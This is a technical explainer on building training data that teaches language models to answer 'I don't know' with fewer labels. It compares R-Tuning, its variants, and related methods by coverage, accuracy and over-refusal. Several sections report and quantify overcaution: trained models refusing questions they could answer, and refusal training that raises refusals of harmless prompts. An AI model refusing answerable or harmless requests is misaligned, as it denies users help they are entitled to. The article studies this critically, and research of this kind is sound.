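# Building training data that teaches language models to say "I don't know" without full labelling

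## What refusal training data is and where labels enter it

Refusal training data is a collection of questions and replies in which some of the replies decline to answer, usually with a fixed sentence such as "I don't know". Developers use it to train a language model that answers everything, including questions it gets wrong, to answer what it can and decline the rest. A refusal here is a reply that declines because the model does not know the answer, which many papers call abstention. Which questions should get a refusal depends on the starting model, which is the model before this training. One model may be able to answer a question about a little-known village that another should refuse.

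The usual way to build refusal training data requires a label for every question, meaning the correct answer as supplied by a dataset or a human annotator. Labels are expensive because somebody has to know the right answer to every training question, and since 2023 several groups have looked for ways to use fewer of them or none at all.

### What fine-tuning on answers does

A language model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large amount of text. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Saying that a model "knows" a fact is shorthand for saying that it answers a question correctly without documents or a search engine.

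Supervised fine-tuning is a second and much shorter round of training, on examples of the behaviour the developer wants. For question answering, each example is a question with a target answer. The model assigns a probability to each token of the target, and the training procedure changes the parameters so that these probabilities rise. In symbols, it minimises the loss

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

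where tᵢ is the i-th token and T is the number of tokens. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, an early method for training refusals, count only the tokens of the reply towards this loss and treat the question as context. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the model could have produced the answer beforehand.

That omission matters for a question such as "Where is Benedict located?", an example from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The reference answer is Hubbard County, but the starting model, Google's PaLM 2-S, answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. Fine-tuning on the question and its reference answer still raises the probability of "Hubbard County". The model can lower its loss by memorising the pair, which is slow, or by learning to guess, answering such questions with a plausible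 place name stated without reservation.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, give the most direct evidence that this happens. They hypothesised that fine-tuning produces a "blind guess", the single distribution of replies that minimises total loss over all the unfamiliar training examples, regardless of the question. They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. When the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were split evenly between B and C, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions drifted towards the same split. When all four letters were equally common in the training data, the predictions drifted towards an even split among the four.

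The same group then ran an experiment with trivia questions. As the test questions became less familiar, a model fine-tuned only on reference answers gave more wrong answers, while a model fine-tuned to say "I don't know" on unfamiliar examples refused more often. The developer can therefore choose how the model responds to unfamiliar questions, and refusal training depends on being able to do so.

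Training on unknown answers also damages facts that the model already had. Gekhman and colleagues counted a question as unknown if the starting model never answered it correctly in 170 attempts, and varied the share of such questions in the training data. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on test questions fell as it learned them. A simple linear fit described the pattern well (R² = 0.86):

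accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples).

Learning the locations of unfamiliar places also lowered the model's accuracy on other kinds of questions, such as who founded what. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to give answers with no basis in its knowledge.

More recent work attributes the lost facts to a different mechanism. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tracked its accuracy on a separate set of facts it already knew. That accuracy peaked at 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such drop.

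Kaplan and colleagues then invented places, giving some of them realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others random identifiers. Training on a million facts about the places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, while a million facts about the places with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. If the main cause were a general habit of answering without knowledge, both sets should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts. The researchers conclude that new facts overwrite stored facts about similar-looking things.

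Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, describe models doing something closer to guessing. They fine-tuned models on invented biographies in which one attribute, such as a person's university subject, was entirely new. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people whose details the models had already learned, and accuracy on unrelated real-world questions also fell. The models' internal attention to the person's name had weakened, so their answers depended more on the surrounding wording.

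These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Kang and colleagues measured replies to questions the model could not answer, whereas Kaplan and colleagues use "hallucination" for a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right. Both problems have the same source and the same remedy, which is to keep answers the model doesn't know out of the training targets.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing harmful requests

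Language models also decline requests for dangerous or illegal help. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) distinguish these refusals, where a model should not comply, from those where it cannot. They sorted refusals into 16 categories and annotated more than 8,600 examples from public fine-tuning datasets, after finding that earlier taxonomies dealt mostly with "should not" refusals. Labels for harmful requests depend on policy and can be the same for every model, but labels for unknown questions depend on what the particular model knows.

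Knowledge refusals and safety refusals nevertheless interact in training. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the internal activations behind each and found that they largely share a direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agree most. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, likewise found that pushing a model along the direction for one kind changes how often it refuses for the other. The order of training also matters. In Son and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B refused 26.4% of a set of harmless prompts before any extra training and 59.6% after training on knowledge refusals alone. The rate was 15.2% when safety training followed knowledge training and 74.8% when it came first. This is probably partly because they chose safety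 data that also teaches models to answer harmless requests, so it can correct excess caution only if it comes last. Their activation comparison is limited because its "unknown" prompts concern people and things that do not exist, which is an easier case than a real fact the model lacks. Even so, anyone who trains a model to say "I don't know" should check afterwards that it still helps with ordinary requests.

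### Four places where labels can enter

Labels can enter refusal training data at four points: deciding which questions are unknown, setting the target reply for unknown questions, setting the target reply for known questions, and choosing a threshold. A method can avoid labels at one point and still use them at another, so a claim that it works without labels needs checking at all four.

Labels are used mainly to sort questions into those the model knows the answer to and those it doesn't. Labelled sorting runs the starting model on each question and compares its answer with the reference answer. Label-free sorting uses signs of the model's own uncertainty, such as disagreement among repeated answers or a low probability for the answer it gives. If the model gives a wrong answer consistently or with high probability, the question is wrongly counted as known.

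Developers cannot skip sorting altogether. Kang and colleagues trained another model on the same number of "I don't know" replies without tying them to unfamiliar questions, and its refusals were unrelated to what it knew. *KARL* (2026), a paper on training refusals by reinforcement learning, points out that the limits of knowledge differ between models, so developers must probe each model separately rather than reuse an earlier sort. Reference answers can be reused across models. Label-free sorting removes the need to collect them, but developers must still run every new model on every question.

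In replacement, the developer puts a refusal in place of the answer to an unknown question, so the target reply needs no label. Appending keeps the reference answer and adds "I am unsure" after it, so the developer needs the correct answers to the questions the model gets wrong. Appending also keeps training the model on facts it lacks, with the risks described above.

For a known question, the training target can be the reference answer or the starting model's own answer. The choice makes little difference if the questions were sorted with labels, because a question then counts as known only when the two answers match. It can matter a good deal if they were sorted without labels, because questions the model gets confidently wrong can also count as known. Training on the model's own answer then reinforces the error, while training on the reference answer teaches it a new fact.

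A developer who uses uncertainty scores must choose a threshold above which a question counts as "unknown". Fixing a share in advance, such as the most uncertain half of the questions, takes no labels, but the share may not suit the model. If a model knows 80 of 100 questions and the developer marks 50 as unknown, at least 30 of those marks are wrong. Labels can help set a better threshold, but the method then still depends on labels.

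Three published set-ups differ in where they use labels. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in a follow-up experiment. Zhang and colleagues tested an unsupervised variant of their method that sorts questions without labels but keeps the reference answers as targets. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, use no labels for sorting or for either target. In their main comparison, however, they set the threshold so that their model would answer about as many questions as a rival trained with labels.

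| Set-up | Sorting | Target for unknown questions | Target for known questions | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues, follow-up experiment | Reference answers | Refusal | Reference answer | Fixed rule: never correct in 170 attempts |
| Zhang and colleagues, unsupervised variant | Disagreement among ten answers | Reference answer plus "I am unsure" | Reference answer plus "I am sure" | Fixed share: the most uncertain 50% |
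| Asaria and colleagues | Probability of the model's own answer | Refusal | Model's own answer | Matched to a rival trained with labels |

Testing is a separate matter. Every method needs reference answers for its test questions, because nobody can count correct answers without them.

### Three measures

Suppose a starting model knows the answers to 60 of 100 test questions. After refusal training, it answers 50 questions, 45 of them correctly, and refuses the other 50.

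Coverage, which some papers call the answer rate or engagement, is the share of all questions that the model answers, here 50%. Accuracy on answered questions excludes refusals, so it is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Over-refusal is the share of known questions that the model now refuses. If all 45 correct answers come from the 60 questions it knew before and all five errors are on unknown ones, the model has refused 15 known questions. Over-refusal is then 15 out of 60, or 25%, and the other 35 refusals are correct.

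Papers often report accuracy on answered questions first, but it is not very informative on its own. If the same model answered only ten questions and got them all right, its accuracy would be 100% and its over-refusal 83%. Asaria and colleagues note that a method which refuses more answers fewer and easier questions, so a fair comparison of accuracy needs equal coverage.

Definitions of over-refusal also vary. Itai and colleagues report an over-abstention rate, which is the share of answerable questions that a model declines. In their knowledge test, a question is answerable if it concerns a real thing rather than an invented one. Declining a question about a real but obscure novel therefore counts as over-refusal, even though it may be the right response if the starting model didn't know the answer.

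In their follow-up experiment, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on an even mix of known and unknown questions. When every training question kept its reference answer, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. With "I don't know" as the target for the unknown half, it answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That works out to about 36 right answers per hundred questions, down from 43, while wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22.

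## Two ways to find the questions a model cannot answer: checking answers and measuring disagreement

The most direct way to find out whether a model knows an answer is to ask it the question and check the reply. Three groups built refusal training data this way in late 2023 and early 2024. They differed mainly in how many replies they collected for each question and how many of those had to be correct. One group also tried ranking questions by how much the model's replies disagreed, which needs no labels because the replies aren't checked.

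### Checking one answer per question

Zhang and colleagues call their method R-Tuning, short for refusal-aware instruction tuning. The starting model answers each training question once. For open questions, the researchers check whether the first few tokens of the reply contain the reference answer. For multiple-choice questions, they take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Questions the model gets right go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set.

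The researchers then keep the reference answer for every question and add a fixed prompt after it, "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", followed by "I am sure" in the certain set and "I am unsure" in the uncertain set. For the question "Which country is Georgi Parvanov a citizen of?", if the starting model answered Bulgaria, the target is "Bulgaria" with "I am sure". If it answered Romania, the target is still "Bulgaria", but with "I am unsure". In training, "I am unsure" therefore appears only after correct answers, although at test time it needs to appear after wrong ones.

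At test time, the trained model answers first. The researchers then add the same prompt and the words "I am", and the model completes the sentence. "Unsure" counts as a refusal even though the model has already answered. The model's confidence score is a weighted combination of the probabilities of its answer and its completion of "I am".

Zhang and colleagues' main experiments used two sets of questions. ParaRel contains short factual questions like the one about Parvanov, and MMLU contains four-option exam questions on 57 subjects. They split each set by subject area and trained only on questions from the first half of the areas (5,575 questions for ParaRel and 2,448 for MMLU). The in-domain test used other questions from the same areas, and the out-of-domain test used questions from the remaining areas. They started from OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, where the number is the parameter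 count in billions.

Since every answer comes with a confidence score, the researchers could use average precision, a measure that needs no cut-off between answering and refusing. It ranks the n test answers from most to least confident. P(k) is the share of the top k answers that are correct, and R(k) is the share of all correct answers that fall within the top k. Then

AP = Σ (R(k) − R(k−1)) × P(k), for k from 1 to n, with R(0) = 0.

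R(k) rises only when the k-th answer is correct, so average precision is the mean of P(k) over the positions of the correct answers. For example, a model might give five answers, three of them correct. If the answers, ranked from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3, or 0.92. If both wrong answers come first, it is (0.33 + 0.50 + 0.60) / 3, or 0.48. A random order over many questions gives a score close to the model's accuracy. Average precision can therefore rise because the model's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones or because the model gets more answers right.

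R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the same reference answers in ten of twelve comparisons. On in-domain ParaRel questions, the gain was under half a point for every model. LLaMA-13B gained much more on in-domain MMLU (68.9 against 51.9) and out-of-domain ParaRel (77.3 against 64.1). The R-Tuning models also declined to answer 87% to 99% of questions that have no answer, such as why mice can catch cats. Models with ordinary fine-tuning declined 1% to 35%, although the prompt allowed them to refuse.

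### Checking ten answers per question

A single answer is an unreliable test, because a model may guess correctly once or get a question wrong that it usually gets right. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) collected ten answers to each question from Llama 2 Chat 13B, sampling at temperature 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely one. The share of the ten answers that are correct is the question's expected accuracy. They classed a question as unknown if its expected accuracy was below 0.1, so one correct answer in ten was enough to make it known.

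Their training data came from 8,000 questions in the trivia dataset TriviaQA, chosen so that the starting model knew about half. Their basic version, Absolute, differs from R-Tuning in that it replaces the answer to an unknown question with a refusal: "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question." For a known question, the target is one of the model's own correct answers. They used the labels only to check answers.

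They also tried two ways of using more of the information in the ten answers. The first, Confidence, puts a phrase such as "I'm fairly confident that" before a known answer, and the wording depends on the expected accuracy. The second, Multisample, makes each of the ten answers a separate training example and replaces the wrong ones with refusals. A question that the model gets right nine times out of ten contributes nine answers and one refusal.

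To score the results, Yang and colleagues compared each model's replies before and after training. The prudence score covers questions that the starting model failed to answer correctly:

prudence = refusals / (refusals + wrong answers).

The over-conservativeness score is the share of the starting model's correctly answered questions that the trained model refuses. It is the same as over-refusal. The honesty score is the average of prudence and (1 − over-conservativeness). A model scores 50% for honesty if it refuses every question or none.

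| Training | Prudence (%) | Over-conservativeness (%) | Honesty (%) | Accuracy over all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| None, with a prompt allowing refusals | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Absolute | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Confidence, in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

All three kinds of training did better than the prompt, but the honesty score makes Multisample look better than it is. The score weights the two rates equally, although the starting model got about 74 of every 100 questions right and 26 wrong. Per hundred questions, Multisample refused about 12 that the starting model had got right and at most 18 that it had got wrong. Absolute refused about 7 and at most 13, respectively. Compared with Absolute, Multisample therefore lost four or five more correct answers per hundred questions and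 avoided about five more wrong ones.

Yang and colleagues considered existing sets of unanswerable questions too easy to recognise, so they wrote a harder test of 1,000 questions. Each asked who wrote a particular scientific paper from 2023, which the model could not know. The model trained with Absolute refused only 34% of these questions, compared with 80% for Confidence in words and 86% for Multisample. Sorting questions correctly and replacing the unknown answers was evidently not enough to make the model refuse reliably on a new kind of question.

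The models did worse on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. After training on trivia alone, the Multisample model had a prudence score of 9.5%. When the researchers added 284 MMLU questions to the training data, its prudence rose to 79.0%, but its over-conservativeness also rose, from 4.2% to 44.6%. The same addition raised the Confidence in words model's prudence to only 14.6%.

The low threshold probably explains much of the difference. A model that guesses among four options has a 25% chance of being right each time, so its chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Confidence would count nearly all such questions as known, whereas Multisample turns each wrong guess into a refusal.

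These results also qualify Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that refusal is a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. They based it on finding higher average precision on a sixth dataset after training on five together. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of how individual training examples affect refusals, cites later evidence that refusal training generalises poorly across domains.

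Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, also sampled ten answers per question but counted a question as known only if all ten were correct. They built their "Idk" (I don't know) dataset from about 87,600 TriviaQA questions. They paired unknown questions with a fixed refusal and known ones with one of the model's own correct answers. A question that the model gets right six times in ten is known under Yang and colleagues' rule but unknown under this one. R-Tuning could put it in either set, depending on the single answer it checks.

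The strict rule produced a very cautious model. It marked 45% of the test questions as known for Llama 2 Chat 7B. After fine-tuning, the model answered 28.6% of all questions correctly and 6.0% wrongly, so coverage was about 35% and accuracy on answered questions was about 83%. The model refused another 19.2% of all questions that were marked as known, so over-refusal was about 43% of the known questions. Further training on pairs of better and worse replies raised correct answers to 39.3% but lowered correct refusals from 46.2% to 38.6%.

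Cheng and colleagues then trained the same Llama model on data sorted by which questions other models could answer. Wrongful refusals rose from 19.2% of all questions to 27.7% with data built for a Mistral model, and to 36.4% with data built for a Baichuan model. Part of the reason is that those datasets contained more refusals, and training a model on more refusals makes it refuse more often.

The sorting is imperfect even with reference answers. Cheng and colleagues checked whether each reply contained the reference answer, a method that agrees with human judges about 90% of the time on TriviaQA. The method therefore counts some correct replies as wrong and some wrong replies as correct.

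### Measuring disagreement

A developer without reference answers can still test a model by asking it the same question several times. The replies should mostly agree if the model can answer the question and vary if it can't. Zhang and colleagues used this idea in R-Tuning-U, an unsupervised variant of their method.

The measure came from *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which used disagreement to decide where human labels would help most. The researchers needed a handful of questions for people to answer with written-out reasoning, as examples for a prompt. They asked a model each candidate question ten times and gave people the ones with the most varied answers. Performance levelled off at about ten answers per question. Asking the model to rate its own confidence worked much less well, because it was usually overconfident.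 Shizhe Diao, who led the research, also worked on R-Tuning.

R-Tuning-U has five steps:

1. Ask the starting model each training question ten times at temperature 0.7.
2. Count how often each distinct answer occurs and calculate the entropy of the answers.
3. Rank the questions by entropy.
4. Mark the half with the highest entropy "I am unsure" and the other half "I am sure".
5. Append these verdicts to the reference answers and fine-tune the model as in ordinary R-Tuning.

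Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread. If p(a) is the share of the ten answers that are a, then

u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where the sum runs over the distinct answers and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the model answers Paris six times, Lyon three times and Nice once. The three terms are 0.6 × 0.51 = 0.31, 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.36 and 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.23, which add up to about 0.90. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0. Ten different answers give ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible value.

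Counting distinct answers is simpler than calculating entropy, but it ignores how often each answer occurs. A five-five split between two answers has an entropy of 0.69, while a split of eight, one and one has 0.64. The even split is therefore slightly more uncertain by entropy, even though it contains fewer distinct answers. Both measures count differently worded answers as different even when they mean the same thing, a problem that later methods address by calculating entropy over meanings.

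The ten answers are needed only to prepare the data. Once trained, the model generates just one answer and one verdict per question, whereas filtering by disagreement at test time requires ten answers to every user question.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether disagreement and wrong answers go together. They took questions that labels had already sorted into those a model got right and those it got wrong, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo each one five times. On ParaRel, the average entropy of the answers was 0.74 for questions LLaMA-13B had got wrong and 0.44 for those it had got right. For OpenLLaMA-3B on MMLU, the difference was small, at 0.39 for wrong and 0.35 for right. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against evidence, entropy was lower for the questions the same model had got wrong, at 0.22 against 0.41. Because the repeated answers came from a different model, entropy here reflects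 how hard a question is in general more than what any one model knows. Even so, the results suggest that disagreement is a better sign of wrong answers on short factual questions than on questions with fixed options.

### The comparison with labelled sorting

Zhang and colleagues trained the same three models with R-Tuning and R-Tuning-U. Both versions used the same questions and reference answers, so the training data differed only in which questions were labelled "sure" and which "unsure". The scores are average precision, in per cent.

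| Test questions | Starting model | R-Tuning (labelled sorting) | R-Tuning-U (label-free sorting) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, in-domain | OpenLLaMA-3B | 93.23 | 93.33 | +0.10 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 93.64 | 94.39 | +0.75 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 94.44 | 95.39 | +0.95 |
| ParaRel, out-of-domain | OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.41 | 71.98 | +2.57 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 74.61 | 76.44 | +1.83 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 77.30 | 80.87 | +3.57 |
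| MMLU, in-domain | OpenLLaMA-3B | 24.96 | 24.60 | −0.36 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 59.05 | 64.69 | +5.64 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 68.87 | 66.00 | −2.87 |
| MMLU, out-of-domain | OpenLLaMA-3B | 24.75 | 25.52 | +0.77 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 68.69 | 67.70 | −0.99 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 77.41 | 72.66 | −4.75 |

R-Tuning-U scored higher in all six ParaRel comparisons but in only two of the six on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it "generally achieves a higher AP score", which is accurate for ParaRel but overstated for MMLU. One of its two MMLU wins was with OpenLLaMA-3B, which answered about a quarter of the questions correctly, no better than guessing. Ranking such answers at random would produce an average precision of 25%, so neither OpenLLaMA-3B result on MMLU is evidence of how well the model sorts right answers from wrong ones. In the other four MMLU comparisons, R-Tuning-U was ahead once, by 5.6 points, and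 behind three times, by 1.0 to 4.8 points.

The format of the questions may explain part of this. With four options, entropy cannot exceed ln 4, or 1.39, and a model that favours the letter B will look consistent even on questions it cannot answer. But labelled sorting also has trouble with multiple choice, since about one random guess in four is right. The format also doesn't explain why LLaMA-7B gained on in-domain questions while LLaMA-13B lost. Some of the smaller differences could be chance, since there is only one result for each combination.

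The ParaRel results show that labelled sorting is not always better than unlabelled sorting. One possible reason is that R-Tuning checks only one answer per question, while R-Tuning-U uses ten. A fairer comparison would use a labelled method that also samples ten answers, such as Yang and colleagues' or Cheng and colleagues', but this experiment did not include one. Average precision also does not measure over-refusal, because it depends on whether a model ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones, wherever the line between "sure" and "unsure" falls.

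### How much R-Tuning-U depends on labels

Zhang and colleagues say an advantage of R-Tuning-U is that it "does not require the labels of ...". Their experiment avoided labels only when sorting the questions. It still used the labels of uncertain questions, because it kept the reference answers in both halves.

A developer could do without reference answers for the uncertain half by replacing them with refusals. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a variant called R-Tuning-R, but they used reference answers to sort the questions. The "sure" half would still need reference answers, unless the developer used the model's own most frequent answers instead. The scores in the table do not show how well either change would work if the questions were sorted without labels.

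The reference answers also raised those scores considerably. LLaMA-13B answered 41.5% of in-domain ParaRel questions correctly before fine-tuning and 70.5% after R-Tuning-U. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers reached 66.5%, so most of the improvement probably came from the answers rather than the verdicts. A version trained on the model's own answers would lose much of this benefit, so its average precision would probably fall.

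In the "sure" half, confidently wrong answers do more harm because of the appended verdict. Suppose the starting model replies "music" all ten times when asked what field the physicist Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in. The training target becomes "Physics" followed by "I am sure", so the model learns to claim certainty about a fact it did not know.

### What the fixed half does

A 50% cut mislabels some questions even when the ranking is perfect, unless the model knows the answers to exactly half of them. In the earlier example of a model that knows 80 of 100 answers, the cut wrongly marks 30 known questions as "unsure". These make up three-fifths of the "unsure" examples and more than a third of the questions the model can answer. Mistakes in the ranking add more wrong labels.

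Models of that strength existed when Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 Chat 70B answered 84.6% of trivia questions correctly. Marking half of those questions "unsure" would mislabel at least 34.6% of the data, or about 41% of the questions the model could answer.

For the weaker models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the cut mostly made the opposite error. Before fine-tuning, the three models answered 36% to 42% of in-domain ParaRel questions and 21% to 41% of in-domain MMLU questions correctly. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, at least 8% to 29% of the training examples, depending on the model and dataset, were labelled "I am sure" although the model could not answer them. LLaMA-7B knew about 27% of the MMLU questions, so by the same estimate at least 23% of its examples were wrongly labelled "I am sure".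 Yet that model also had R-Tuning-U's largest gain over labelled sorting. Average precision can hide a misplaced cut, because a model may rank its answers well and still draw the line between "sure" and "unsure" in the wrong place.

The trained models seem to have learned the half-and-half split. After R-Tuning-U, LLaMA-7B gave "I am sure" an average probability of 50% on in-domain ParaRel questions and 51% on in-domain MMLU questions, while its accuracy was 65% on ParaRel and 42% on MMLU. It was too cautious on the easier ParaRel questions and too confident on the harder MMLU ones, as one would expect if it had learned to be sure about half the time. A fixed entropy threshold would let the share of training questions labelled "sure" vary with the model, but the developer would still have to choose the threshold.

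### Wrong answers that never vary

Changing the cut-off does not help with confidently wrong answers, because a question with ten identical wrong answers has the same entropy as one with ten identical right answers. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are. They took wrong answers given at temperature 0, sampled fifteen more answers to each question, and called an error self-consistent if all sixteen answers meant the same thing.

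In Qwen and Llama models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly as the models grew, while other errors became much rarer. Disagreement therefore catches a smaller share of the mistakes that larger models make.

Tan and colleagues also tested how well entropy over meanings separates wrong answers from right ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The low scores follow largely from the definition of self-consistent errors as those that don't vary. A second model may help to find these errors, since Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a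 self-consistent error.

Labelled sorting would mark these questions unknown, but the model might not learn to refuse them. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compares wrong answers that drew on what the model had stored about the subject of the question with wrong answers that had little connection to it. A LLaMA model trained to refuse questions with unconnected errors refused 82% of new questions of that type, but only 28% of those where the error drew on stored knowledge. When the researchers trained directly on errors that drew on stored knowledge, the refusal rate for new questions of that type was still only 33%. If many confidently wrong answers draw on stored knowledge, labels would improve the sorting of those questions much more than they improve the trained model's behaviour.

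## Replacing the answer with a refusal, and what it costs

R-Tuning keeps the reference answer to every training question, even those the starting model got wrong. Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant, R-Tuning-R, which replaces the answer with a refusal when the starting model got the question wrong. The resulting models answered fewer than half of the questions in every test.

### How R-Tuning-R builds its data

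R-Tuning-R sorts the questions as R-Tuning does, by checking one answer to each against the reference answer. A known question keeps its reference answer with nothing added. For an unknown question, the target is one of 16 phrases, such as "The answer is unknown", "It is difficult to predict" or "I'm not sure". To vary the refusals, Zhang and colleagues took these phrases from the work that introduced SelfAware, a dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions.

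The wording of a refusal can make it false. "I'm not sure" describes only what the speaker knows, but "It is impossible to know" and "There is no definitive answer" are claims about the question. When the researchers asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, the conventionally fine-tuned model wrongly answered Lyon. The model trained to refuse avoided naming a wrong city, but its reply that it was impossible to know was still false, since the reference answer is Paris. A phrase that mentions only the model's knowledge would avoid this problem.

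Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for preferring appending. Replacement discards correct answers that the model could have learned from. The resulting model also cannot give an answer and a confidence together, so they could not rank its answers by confidence to calculate average precision. Instead, they scored R-Tuning-R by its accuracy on the questions it answered.

The discarded answers clearly helped LLaMA-7B on ParaRel, but how much depended on the test. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the reference answers raised its accuracy from 37.8% to 63.7% on in-domain questions, but only from 34.4% to 43.4% on out-of-domain ones. Part of the in-domain gain may come from learning which answers are common for each kind of question, since the training and test questions cover the same areas. Gekhman and colleagues' finding that training on answers the model doesn't know damages its existing knowledge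 is also a reason not to keep them.

### Correct answers per hundred questions

R-Tuning-R had higher accuracy on answered questions than ordinary fine-tuning in all twelve combinations of model and test set. For LLaMA-7B on in-domain ParaRel, the figures were 86.0% and 63.7%. But the R-Tuning-R model answered only 44.1% of the questions, and the other model answered all of them. Multiplying coverage by accuracy gives the share of all questions that each model got right:

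44.11% × 85.95% = 37.9%.

The starting model got 37.8% right, so refusal training barely changed the number of correct answers, while ordinary fine-tuning added about 26 per hundred questions. On in-domain MMLU, the same calculation gives 4.4% (9.56% × 46.35%), compared with 26.8% for the starting model and 33.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues also report how accurate the starting model was on just those questions that the trained model chose to answer. This makes it possible to work out over-refusal:

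over-refusal = 1 − (coverage × starting model's accuracy on those questions) / starting model's accuracy on all questions.

On in-domain ParaRel, the starting LLaMA-7B model answered 37.8 of every 100 questions correctly. The trained model attempted 44.1 of every 100, and the starting model had been right on 72.2% of those, or 31.9. The trained model therefore refused 5.9 questions that the starting model got right, or 16% of the starting model's correct answers. It made up for this loss with additional correct answers on the questions it attempted.

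The table applies both calculations to all twelve combinations. All figures are percentages, and the three "correct" columns are shares of all questions.

| Test questions | Starting model | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Correct: R-Tuning-R | Correct: starting model | Correct: ordinary fine-tuning | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, in-domain | OpenLLaMA-3B | 44.7 | 82.8 | 37.0 | 36.2 | 60.6 | 12 |
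| | LLaMA-7B | 44.1 | 86.0 | 37.9 | 37.8 | 63.7 | 16 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 44.0 | 87.1 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 66.5 | 17 |
| ParaRel, out-of-domain | OpenLLaMA-3B | 40.8 | 44.0 | 18.0 | 30.2 | 38.7 | 37 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 28.1 | 69.5 | 19.5 | 34.4 | 43.4 | 49 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 30.2 | 76.1 | 23.0 | 34.5 | 41.8 | 40 |
| MMLU, in-domain | OpenLLaMA-3B | 5.8 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 21.2 | 21.1 | 95 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 9.6 | 46.4 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 33.3 | 85 |
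| | LLaMA-13B | 42.5 | 57.5 | 24.4 | 41.4 | 43.0 | 43 |
| MMLU, out-of-domain | OpenLLaMA-3B | 2.4 | 24.6 | 0.6 | 25.4 | 23.9 | 97 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 13.0 | 55.6 | 7.2 | 31.1 | 38.6 | 82 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 48.3 | 67.3 | 32.5 | 47.6 | 51.2 | 37 |

Accuracy on answered questions hides the loss of correct answers most clearly when the subject changes on ParaRel. On these out-of-domain questions, the trained LLaMA-13B refused 40% of the questions that the starting model had got right, and its correct answers fell from 34.5 to 23.0 per hundred. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was 76.1%, compared with 34.5% for the starting model.

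Wrong answers also fell sharply, from 65.5 to 7.2 per hundred, so the model avoided about five errors for each correct answer it lost. That would be a good trade-off for a medical reference tool and perhaps a poor one for a quiz game. A developer cannot determine this ratio from accuracy on answered questions.

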